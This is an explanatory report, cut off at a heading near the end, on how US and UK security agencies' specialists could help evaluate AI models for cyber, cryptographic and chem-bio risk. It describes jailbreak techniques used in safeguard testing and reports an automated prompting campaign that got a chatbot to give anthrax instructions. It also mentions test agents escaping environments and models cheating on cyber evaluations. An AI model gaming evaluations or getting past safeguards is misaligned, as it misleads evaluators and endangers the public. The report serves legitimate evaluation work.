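# National security agencies' technical staff as evaluators of AI models

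## The agencies and what testing an AI model involves

Governments test advanced AI models to find out what people could do with them. Officials worry most about people using them to break into computer networks or make chemical or biological weapons, and they also want to know whether the developer's safeguards would stop someone who tried. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work.

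Evaluations need people who understand how the models behave, and such people are scarce. Much of the skill of working with the most powerful models develops inside the handful of companies that train them, so governments tend to recruit those companies' former employees. The AI Security Institute, Britain's civilian testing body, has a chief technology officer who previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Such experience is hard to replace, but people who leave a company may keep shares in it, have friends there or hope to go back, and a government could reasonably want some testers without those ties.

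Governments already employ some people who could test AI models. Cyber, signals-intelligence and defence-science agencies have technical staff with security clearances who specialise in attacks, defences and dangerous materials. Four of these agencies matter most in the United States and Britain. None was set up to test AI models, and their other work shapes what they can offer.

### The security bodies

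The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals-intelligence agency. It intercepts foreign communications, protects the government's own, and supports operations against adversaries' computer networks. It belongs to the Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense, and NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* describes it as a combat support agency whose analysts and engineers deploy alongside troops. NSA's *Operating Under Legal Authorities* lists several sources of its powers. Executive Order 12333 covers its foreign intelligence work, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 applies when it compels American service providers to help, and a presidential memorandum puts it in charge of security for "national security systems", the government networks that carry classified and military traffic.

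General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the NSA AI Security Center in September 2023 as part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the agency works with private industry and foreign partners, according to Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Nakasone's list of its tasks, which Breaking Defense reported, included "evaluation methodology", but the stated goal was the safe adoption of AI in national security systems and by defence contractors. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* (the Center's present name) similarly defines AI security as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". An engineer can be very good at protecting a model's training data from tampering without knowing how to assess how well the model writes attack code. The Center was assigned that kind of assessment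 a year after its launch, when President Joe Biden's national security memorandum on AI of October 2024 directed the NSA to develop, through the Center, classified tests of how far AI models could help with offensive cyber operations. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 went further and gave the NSA the task of judging new models against a secret benchmark, as heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reported.

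The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, leads operational cybersecurity for federal civilian networks and is the national coordinator for critical infrastructure such as power and water. Congress set it up within the Department of Homeland Security in 2018. Under its founding statute, *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* in the U.S. Code, it responds to cyber incidents and gives technical help to infrastructure owners who ask for it. The same statute makes the department responsible for assessing how vulnerable that infrastructure is, including how likely particular attacks are to succeed. CISA's specialists therefore know infrastructure from the defender's side, including which equipment a utility runs, how old it is and what an intruder could break. The law also provides for staff on loan from other agencies, including the NSA, the CIA and the FBI.

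Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does much of the work that CISA does, but it is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. The government formed it in 2016 from parts of GCHQ, the domestic security service MI5 and other bodies. As the national technical authority for cyber security, it advises the rest of government and industry on technical matters, and it handles serious incidents. According to guidance from the ICO, the data-protection regulator, it also monitors incidents, issues early warnings and assesses threats under the rules on the security of essential services.

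The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is an executive agency of the Ministry of Defence and, unlike the other agencies, is neither an intelligence agency nor mainly a cyber body. It has about 4,800 staff, most of them scientists, engineers and analysts, at Porton Down in Wiltshire and Portsdown Hill in Hampshire. Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons* lists AI and cyber among more than 20 specialities, but the laboratory's rarest expertise is in chemical and biological defence. Its scientists identified the nerve agent Novichok within days of the Salisbury attack in 2018, and its technicians run high-containment areas for biological work at Porton Down. Dstl's funding is also unusual. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl)* (2025), the laboratory recovers its operating costs by charging customers across the ministry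 and wider government, so another department that wants its chemists for a model test should expect to pay.

### The civilian institutes

Both countries also have a civilian body that works mainly on AI models. The UK's is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before and after release. Until February 2025 it was called the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name in Munich, along with a narrower focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime. ADS Advance's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) named Dstl and the NCSC as partners in that work. The institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer.

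The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI cannot require developers to hand over models, and instead signs voluntary agreements with them. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. CAISI also examines foreign systems, such as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai.

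CAISI's mandate is to lead "unclassified" evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre coordinates with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies, but another body has to lead any test that depends on classified information.

As that title shows, the American names have changed. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), numbered 14434 according to STL.News (2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" on their websites and in their reports and letters. The order gives the new term the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so nothing technical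 changed (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). CAISI became CAISSI, and the NSA's unit became the Super Intelligence Security Center. CISA kept its name. The order leaves older documents unchanged, and most of the relevant record predates it, so this report uses the older names, CAISI and NSA AI Security Center, from here on.

### Kinds of test

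The cheapest evaluation is a set of questions with known answers. Testers give a model several hundred questions on a subject such as virology or network security, and a program counts the correct answers. Anyone can repeat the test on the next model and compare the scores. However, a model that answers correctly may still be unable to apply that knowledge to a practical task, and it may have seen the questions, or similar ones, in its training data.

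Automated tasks come closer to testing what a model can do. The model works as an agent, using software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step without human help. Testers might give it a deliberately vulnerable server with a secret string of characters hidden inside. The agent shows that it has broken in by returning the string, which a program can check without an expert reading the transcript. Testers run each task many times because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They also have to check how it succeeded, since it may have found the answer online or exploited a fault in the scoring.

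A cyber range is a simulated network, perhaps with an office's worth of machines, user accounts and defences, on which a person or a model attempts an attack. A single task tests whether a model can exploit one weakness, while a range also tests whether it can get from an initial foothold to the target machine and recover when a step fails. How well the result predicts performance on real networks depends on how closely the range resembles them. Many ranges, for instance, have no defenders who respond, so an attack that succeeds there might well fail against an alert security team.

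Such tests are risky because an agent that is good at breaking into computers may also escape the test environment. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for managing this risk. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices advise developers and testers to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. They therefore recommend using each machine for only one run, restricting network access to an approved list and keeping a way to stop the agent quickly. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI and the NSA AI Security Center wrote the document with CISA, drawing partly on CAISI's experience of running secure tests.

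In red-teaming, people play the attacker. A specialist spends hours or days with the model, following up promising answers, noticing when a confident reply is wrong and changing her approach. She can find things that no one thought to include in a question set. But her findings are harder to compare than question-set results, because another specialist would have tested the model differently, and the model may do poorly only because she had a bad day or a bad idea.

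Unlike these methods, an uplift trial directly measures how much difference a model makes to a human attacker, who could otherwise use a search engine. The organisers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give both the same task and the same time, and let one group use the model while the other has only the internet. Uplift is the difference between the groups' results. Small groups give imprecise estimates. Suppose each group has 30 people, and 6 succeed without the model and 12 with it. The success rate doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 23 points either way, so the trial cannot rule out that the model made no difference. Larger trials cost more and take longer. For weapons work, the organisers must also find a harmless substitute for the real task, and it may be unclear how well the substitute represents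 it.

Testers separately assess how well safeguards prevent harmful use. A model may be able to explain how to do harm but refuse, a filter may block the answer, or the company may spot the user's behaviour and close the account. The tester tries to get past these defences with disguised requests, invented roles, or harmful questions split into innocent-looking parts, and records how much time and skill it took. Whether anyone can get through is rarely a useful measure by itself, because the answer is so often yes. These tests are even less informative for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing and run it without the company's filters.

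### Why elicitation decides the result

All these scores depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. The number of attempts also affects the score, and it matters for security because an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked needs only one success. Suppose a model solves a hacking task one time in ten. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure. A tester who allows ten independent attempts has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing at least one success, and with thirty attempts the chance is about 96 per cent.

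Other testing choices can matter as much. A model may complete a task when it can run its own code and keep notes, but fail the same task in a plain chat window. Further training on a few hundred worked examples may bring out an ability that ordinary prompts do not. A model that refuses to write an exploit gets the same zero as one that cannot write it, so people who test capability often ask the developer for a version without the safeguards.

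Testers who get a model to perform a task have proved that it can, at least under those conditions, but a failed attempt shows only that they could not get it to with their setup and budget. Outsiders may have months to do better once the model is public. A government that relies on a weak test will therefore tend to underestimate what the model can do.

A specialist from the NSA or the NCSC can recognise a serious intrusion and say which tasks are worth setting. But getting a model to produce its best attempt is a different skill, and the one most concentrated in AI companies, which complicates the case for using agency staff.

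### Classification and clearance

Agency staff also differ from other testers in what the law lets them see and say. In the United States, an authorised official classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much its disclosure could damage national security. Britain's levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret. A security clearance is the government's permission for a person to see material up to a stated level, granted after investigators look into their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct.

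A security clearance does not give its holder access to every file at that level. The holder must also need the information for their work, and the most sensitive intelligence is divided into compartments that each require separate approval. Two people with identical clearances may therefore be unable to discuss their work with each other. Classified information may be read only in a classified environment, meaning premises and computers that the government has approved for secret work and separated from public networks. Agency staff are used to moving between classified and unclassified environments, and NSA recruiters advertise access to both as an attraction of the job.

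Classification applies to information, whatever form it takes. If a tester builds a task around a classified intrusion technique, the task is classified, and the transcript of the model's attempt usually is too. The score may also be classified if it reveals what the agency can do.

Suppose an NSA specialist joins a CAISI test and watches a model propose a way into a common make of router. She knows from intelligence reports that a foreign service already uses that method. Her uncleared colleague asks whether the result is important. A plain "yes" could reveal what the NSA has seen, and a foreign service that heard of it might change its methods. Only an official with authority over the information can declassify it or approve a version that leaves out the source. If she speaks without that approval, she may be committing a crime under American espionage law, as her British counterpart may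 be under the Official Secrets Act 1989. She can ask for approval, or raise the point with a CAISI colleague who has the right clearance and a need to know, if there is one. More CAISI staff could be cleared, but vetting is slow. The developer's engineers, who would have to fix the problem, may well have no clearance either.

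## What cyber specialists add to a test of hacking ability

The NSA specialist who recognised the router attack knew something she could not tell her colleague. But most of what a person like her can add to a cyber evaluation is ordinary professional judgement about how intrusions succeed and fail, which is not secret. This judgement matters far more at some stages of a test than at others.

### Choosing the threat and writing the tasks

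Testers first have to decide which attackers they are worried about. A gang that extorts money from hospitals wants to break into many poorly secured networks with little effort, while a foreign intelligence service may want to stay unnoticed for months inside one well-secured network. A model could help the gang a great deal and the intelligence service hardly at all. UK AISI therefore starts from the risks it is worried about when it designs its cyber ranges, as Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. The institute had begun with public capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden string. It found them too simple and unrealistic, with little of the monitoring that a real intruder has to avoid.

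Much of what testers need to make this choice is public. In its published assessment of AI's effect on cyber threats up to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI-enabled tools would give a wider range of states and other groups the means to break into systems. Security companies also publish detailed accounts of real break-ins. An agency can add what it knows about attackers who have not been publicly exposed. It might know, for instance, that a hostile service has excellent malware authors but too few people to run fifty operations at once. A model that could run the operations would then be more worrying than one that could write the malware, and the agency could ask for tests of that ability without explaining why.

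Specialists write the tasks and judge how hard they are, a judgment that only people who have done the work can make with any confidence. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 tasks, which the institute had sorted by the experience a person would need to solve them. Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security could usually solve 18 of them. Another 25 called for roughly one to three years in security, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for ten years or more.

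Cyber specialists can also take the test themselves to measure how long its tasks take a person. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has the least evidence for the longest tasks, which now matter most because models do so well on the short ones. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the institute has few human timings for those. An agency could improve the measurement without revealing any secrets by lending ten skilled people for a week.

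Hard tasks can also come from public material. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. An agency could instead write tasks around unpublished flaws it has found. No model could have seen these in training, which would remove one common doubt about high scores. But the tasks would be classified, so the model would have to attempt them in a classified environment.

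### Building a network with defenders

A single vulnerable server is fairly easy to set up for a test, but a realistic office network is harder because real ones accumulate forgotten accounts, reused passwords and temporary permissions that nobody withdrew. Intruders exploit these mistakes. A specialist who has broken into many networks knows which mistakes are common and how an intruder can use one to reach the next, while a tester without that experience may build a network that is far too easy to break into, or impossible.

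This experience is available commercially. According to *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the American security company SpecterOps bases its scenarios on attacks its staff have carried out against paying clients. That is the company's own sales page, but UK AISI has thanked SpecterOps for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks.

Defenders are the more difficult part of a test. Most large organisations have software that looks for suspicious behaviour, and many have a security operations centre, a team that watches the alerts and can cut off an infected machine. An attack that takes 20 hours gives such a team many chances to notice it. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argued that useful tests will probably need active defenders, but warned that these tests are much more complex and expensive and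 that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model that gets past a junior analyst might not get past an experienced team from CISA or the NCSC. The agencies could supply defenders of a known standard for each model tested, which would make the results easier to compare.

### Equipping the model and grading its work

The intrusion specialist matters less in equipping the model. She can choose the hacking tools, but many testers use Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with hundreds of them. The rest is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability, for example by letting it use more tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. UK AISI normally caps its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that cap, and without it always solved the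 sixth as well. The institute allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and expects that recent models would do better with more. A run of that size cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is little compared with the wages of the people who build the range.

The person giving the instructions may not need to know much about hacking either. Sperisen and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, gave people capture-the-flag challenges and the chatbots available in August 2025. The participants struggled with the harder challenges even with eight hours to work on them, and the researchers found no statistically significant uplift from the chatbots. The team later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and the researchers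 mostly had to deal only with frozen processes.

In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read the transcripts rather than rely on automatic grading alone. It is not always clear what counts as cheating. Suppose a model reaches a server through a test account that the builders forgot to delete. An engineer might throw out the result as a fault in the range, while an intrusion specialist might point out that real companies forget to delete test accounts too.

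Failures need the same attention from specialists. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of one range and then stalled. AISI noted that the record of steps alone was not enough to tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task. The difference matters for forecasts because better agent software might fix the second problem within weeks. An experienced hacker could often tell which it was by reading the transcript.

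### Comparing the result with real attackers

A model that can break into a network may still give attackers nothing they lacked. Criminals can already buy stolen passwords and rent ready-made attack tools, and a capable intelligence service has its own staff. Evaluators therefore need to judge whether the model makes attacks cheaper, faster or possible for more people. Published research can answer part of this, as the RAND experiments did for novices. It is much less useful for the most capable states, because it is mostly the agencies watching them that know their costs and failures. An agency could say whether a foreign service already does in an afternoon what a model does in a day. Secret knowledge probably adds most to this comparison, which is also the hardest part for outsiders to check, especially when the threshold is itself classified, as the NSA's is for covered frontier models.

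### The Last Ones

UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" shows how these choices affect a result. It simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of the network). The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and take unfamiliar software apart to see how it works. The range's designers divided the attack into 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, but this is not a measured time.

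In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, the institute reported that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

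Ten attempts are not many. Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, gives these approximate 95 per cent intervals:

| Model | Reported | Attempts finished | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
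| Kimi K3 | by August 2026 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

Each interval is the range of long-run success rates that fit the result reasonably well. Three successes in ten attempts would be unsurprising if the first version of Mythos Preview had a long-run success rate anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent. Across many experiments, intervals calculated this way would contain the actual long-run rate about 95 per cent of the time.

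The increase from three successes to six is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes in 20 attempts at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. Results on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, are better evidence. The first version never finished it, while the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version's failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial systems, though, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

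The intervals also cover only chance variation on this particular range. They don't account for differences between the range and a real network, and AISI listed several ways in which the range was easier. The testers told the model to attack and gave it network access. There were no active defenders or defensive tools, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say for sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

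The range soon became less useful for telling the best models apart. By August 2026 four publicly released closed models had finished it, the most reliable of them in 7 of 10 attempts (an interval of about 40 to 89 per cent), according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, while Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, averaged 17 and finished once. For an open-weight model, that one success matters more than the average, because anyone can download the model and keep trying.

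### Zero Energy, the harder range

UK AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. On 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The builders deliberately left no route through it. The corporate, management and research parts of the network each had their own system for controlling accounts, and administrators had to use a dedicated workstation. Software on the machines looked for attacks. The model began without a login and had to recover the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research network.

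Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with a twelfth ended by an infrastructure fault, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With only 12 runs, the confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is about 76 to 100 per cent, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the newer models and the older one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security reported that both newer models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

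The test still had flaws despite the specialists' help. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, which the institute had not intended. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was switched off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network had none of the cloud services that most companies use, and it still had no human or AI team to respond to an attack. UK AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and to test models from separate starting positions outside and inside the network.

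The institute, which spent five months on the range, also wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Experienced people can judge how hard a network would be for a person to break into, but that seems to be an unreliable guide to how long it will withstand new models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI told readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

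The NCSC was perhaps most useful after the test, when it explained what the result meant for ordinary organisations. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Another laboratory could run the same test, but it would have much less evidence about how typical networks compare with the simulated one.

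### Using a model to test a network

In all these tests, the builders know the network and want to learn about the model. Organisations also use models to look for weaknesses in systems they own. This can look the same as a test, but the results alone don't show how capable the model is. If a model finds 40 flaws in a ministry's network, the model may be very good or the network may be very bad. To judge the model, testers need to know which flaws the network contained, or to give the same network to other models or human experts.

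UK AISI has done this second kind of work on its own research platform. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of the platform, and AISI reported that they found and fixed several real problems. A British government pilot used models to look for flaws in departments' public code. According to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI leaves the lab*, people still had to filter out weak findings and decide what to fix first. Each real flaw then had to go through the usual repair process.

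At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours during a test. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Later that month, an anonymous US official gave AP a more limited account. The official said Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

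There is a large difference between finding a vulnerability and being able to break in with it. The flaw may be in a program that an attacker cannot reach, or a second safeguard may stop anyone who exploits it. Writing a working exploit is also hard. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get with a known vulnerability, from crashing the program to running code of its own choice on the machine. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, the most capable models reached that last stage on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and Kimi K3 reached it on none. A report that a model "found vulnerabilities" could therefore describe anything from a list of possible problems to something close to a break-in.

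Warner's version could still be right, since he may have heard about a different part of the exercise or a later stage. Neither he nor the official gave the public enough detail to decide. They didn't say whether the model started outside the systems or with an ordinary user's account, whether it had their source code, how much people helped it, or whether the NSA's own testers already knew about the flaws. They also didn't say how many systems there were, so "almost all" means little.

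Neither account compared Mythos with anything else. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the administration in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recorded a similar argument from sceptics, who pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Only the agencies could lawfully run several models and a human team against the same systems, which would settle much of this disagreement. The exercise may have been very useful to the people who defend those systems, but the public accounts are weak evidence about Mythos.

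### Cryptography

The case for agency expertise is strongest in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure. Signals-intelligence agencies have made and broken codes for generations, and have sometimes made discoveries before anyone else. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ worked out the principles of public-key encryption, which now protects most internet traffic. Academics found them independently a few years later, and the British government kept GCHQ's work secret until 1997.

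Tests of hacking ability need specialists because a model can make a real discovery that has no practical effect. Suppose a cipher has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and an attacker's computer can try a trillion keys a second. Trying them all would take about ten billion billion years. A shortcut that reduced the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps would make the attack more than 200 million times faster. Cryptographers would be very interested, but the attack would still take about 40 billion years. A shortcut to 2⁶⁰ steps would reduce it to about 13 days, and everyone who used the cipher would have to replace it. Specialists have to work out which kind of shortcut the model has found, what equipment it requires and where the cipher is in use.

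American agencies had to make this sort of judgement in late 2026, after AI companies told them of discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in current use. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, Anthropic said on 30 November that it had discovered a method quantum computers could use even against post-quantum encryption, a newer kind designed to withstand them. Quantum computers can solve some mathematical problems much faster than ordinary machines, but nobody has yet built one powerful enough to break the encryption in general use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assesses research in the field, considered such threats largely hypothetical for now.

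On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that they had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. They still urged government and industry to upgrade faster, because they expected criminals and hostile states to obtain similar capabilities. The same day, the NSA advised agencies with national security systems to move to post-quantum methods and to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately.

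The advice is more urgent than the conclusion, but the two are consistent. Replacing cryptography across a government takes years, and some secrets must be kept for decades. As the NSA warned, adversaries already collect encrypted messages, hoping to decrypt them later. Upgrading the encryption will not protect messages that have already been copied.

Outsiders can check some of this without a security clearance, and university cryptographers are good at it. Where a company publishes its method, mathematicians can check the argument, and cryptographers can often try the attack on a weakened version of the cipher. Independent reviewers can also dispute a company's account of how much its discovery matters.

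The agencies' overall conclusion is harder to check. According to The Paypers, a news site for the payments industry, the agencies did not identify the affected cryptographic systems in their statement or give technical requirements or a timetable. Without those details, outsiders cannot work out how much computing an attack would take or whether the agencies considered old equipment that is hard to replace. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the NSA, which has its own use for weaknesses in foreign networks, knew of any of these methods before the companies did.

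The agencies' conclusion is also worded broadly enough to fit two kinds of attack that call for very different responses. A practical attack on one little-used system would not be widespread, and an attack on nearly everything would not be immediate if it needed a computer that no one has built. A bank can start listing the cryptography it uses and planning replacements without knowing more, but it can't tell from the joint statement whether its own systems are affected.

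## What defence scientists add to tests for chemical and biological weapons

A program can confirm that a model has broken into a server by checking whether the model returned a string hidden there. Tests for chemical and biological weapons have no equivalent check, because the model's help is usually advice, such as which method to use or why an experiment failed. Someone has to judge whether the advice is right and whether it would bring a person closer to a weapon than a library would.

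Testers can usually check laboratory advice by following it, but not for the steps that worry them most. Making a pathogen more dangerous to test a chatbot's instructions would create the danger they are trying to prevent, and might breach the treaties that ban such weapons. They use harmless substitutes, and specialists have to judge how much harder the real work would be.

The answer key to a weapons test is hazardous too. It may be a correct account of how to do something dangerous, with the common mistakes marked, whereas the key to a cyber test may be a string of characters that is useless to a thief. Even the grades can be sensitive. A novice could get a chatbot to write ten different recipes, but she wouldn't know which of them would work unless she saw an expert's marks.

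### Writing and grading the questions

As in cyber tests, specialists first have to decide which attackers they are worried about. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's paper at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposed that evaluators describe the assumed attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before the test starts. Zhang argued that evaluators often leave these assumptions unstated, so two tests that seem to disagree may have assumed different attackers.

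Specialists can split the route to a weapon into stages and work out which ones would stop a given attacker. They then write questions about those stages, or about harmless work that needs the same skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has two private question sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. By 2025 the best models scored about 60 per cent higher than those people in biology, which works out at a score of roughly 61 per cent. The models may still be worse than a virologist at virology, because the human score is for all of biology, and few people could answer hard questions from every part of it.

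For longer tasks, AISI asks a model to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and other language models score it from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means something essential is missing. People still have to decide what is essential, and AISI describes checking the automatic graders as a significant part of its work on methods. It also had a selection of the protocols tried in a laboratory to check the scores.

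A model's correct answer adds little if anyone could find it with a quick search. Specialists can check this by searching themselves, but they know which terms to use and will usually find the answer sooner than a beginner would. A controlled comparison avoids this problem. In one run by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean about 34 per cent of the model group had too.

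Safeguard tests need specialists too, although AI researchers can do the work of getting past the safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four AISI experts, whose team is led by a computer scientist, sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. It takes a bacteriologist to judge whether those instructions would work.

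AISI's testers needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's defences against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The safeguards had clearly improved, but AISI warned that a model's willingness to answer may be a poor guide to risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. Testers can study the safeguards and the usefulness of the answers separately if the developer cooperates. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models without safeguards for AISI's work on biological misuse, according to CyberScoop.

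### Dstl's part

Dstl's chemists and biologists seem well suited to this work. They develop defences against dangerous agents at Porton Down, so they should know which difficulties plausible instructions leave out. According to ADS Advance, the government announced in February 2025 that AISI would partner with Dstl to assess the risks of frontier AI.

Later official documents add little. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) refers only to "defence science agencies", which work with AISI to monitor developments, address cyber threats and build resilience. It does not mention chemical or biological testing as part of that work. The trends report itself describes AISI's chemistry and biology tests without mentioning Dstl. AISI's summer 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, mentions Dstl only in a list of places where strong candidates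 might have worked.

The public record therefore shows a partnership but not what Dstl does in it. None of these documents identifies a joint test or explains whether Dstl's scientists write questions, mark answers or just give occasional advice. The scientists may do a great deal that is not public, since a test of how well a model answers questions about nerve agents would be an obvious thing to keep private. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times.

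AISI also has its own specialists, including weapons inspectors and public health researchers. Its chemical and biological team has virologists, bacteriologists and people with long experience of weapons policy. AISI can work with outside laboratories when it needs experiments. Dstl may therefore add less to that team than it would to a group of software engineers.

### A laboratory trial with a harmless virus

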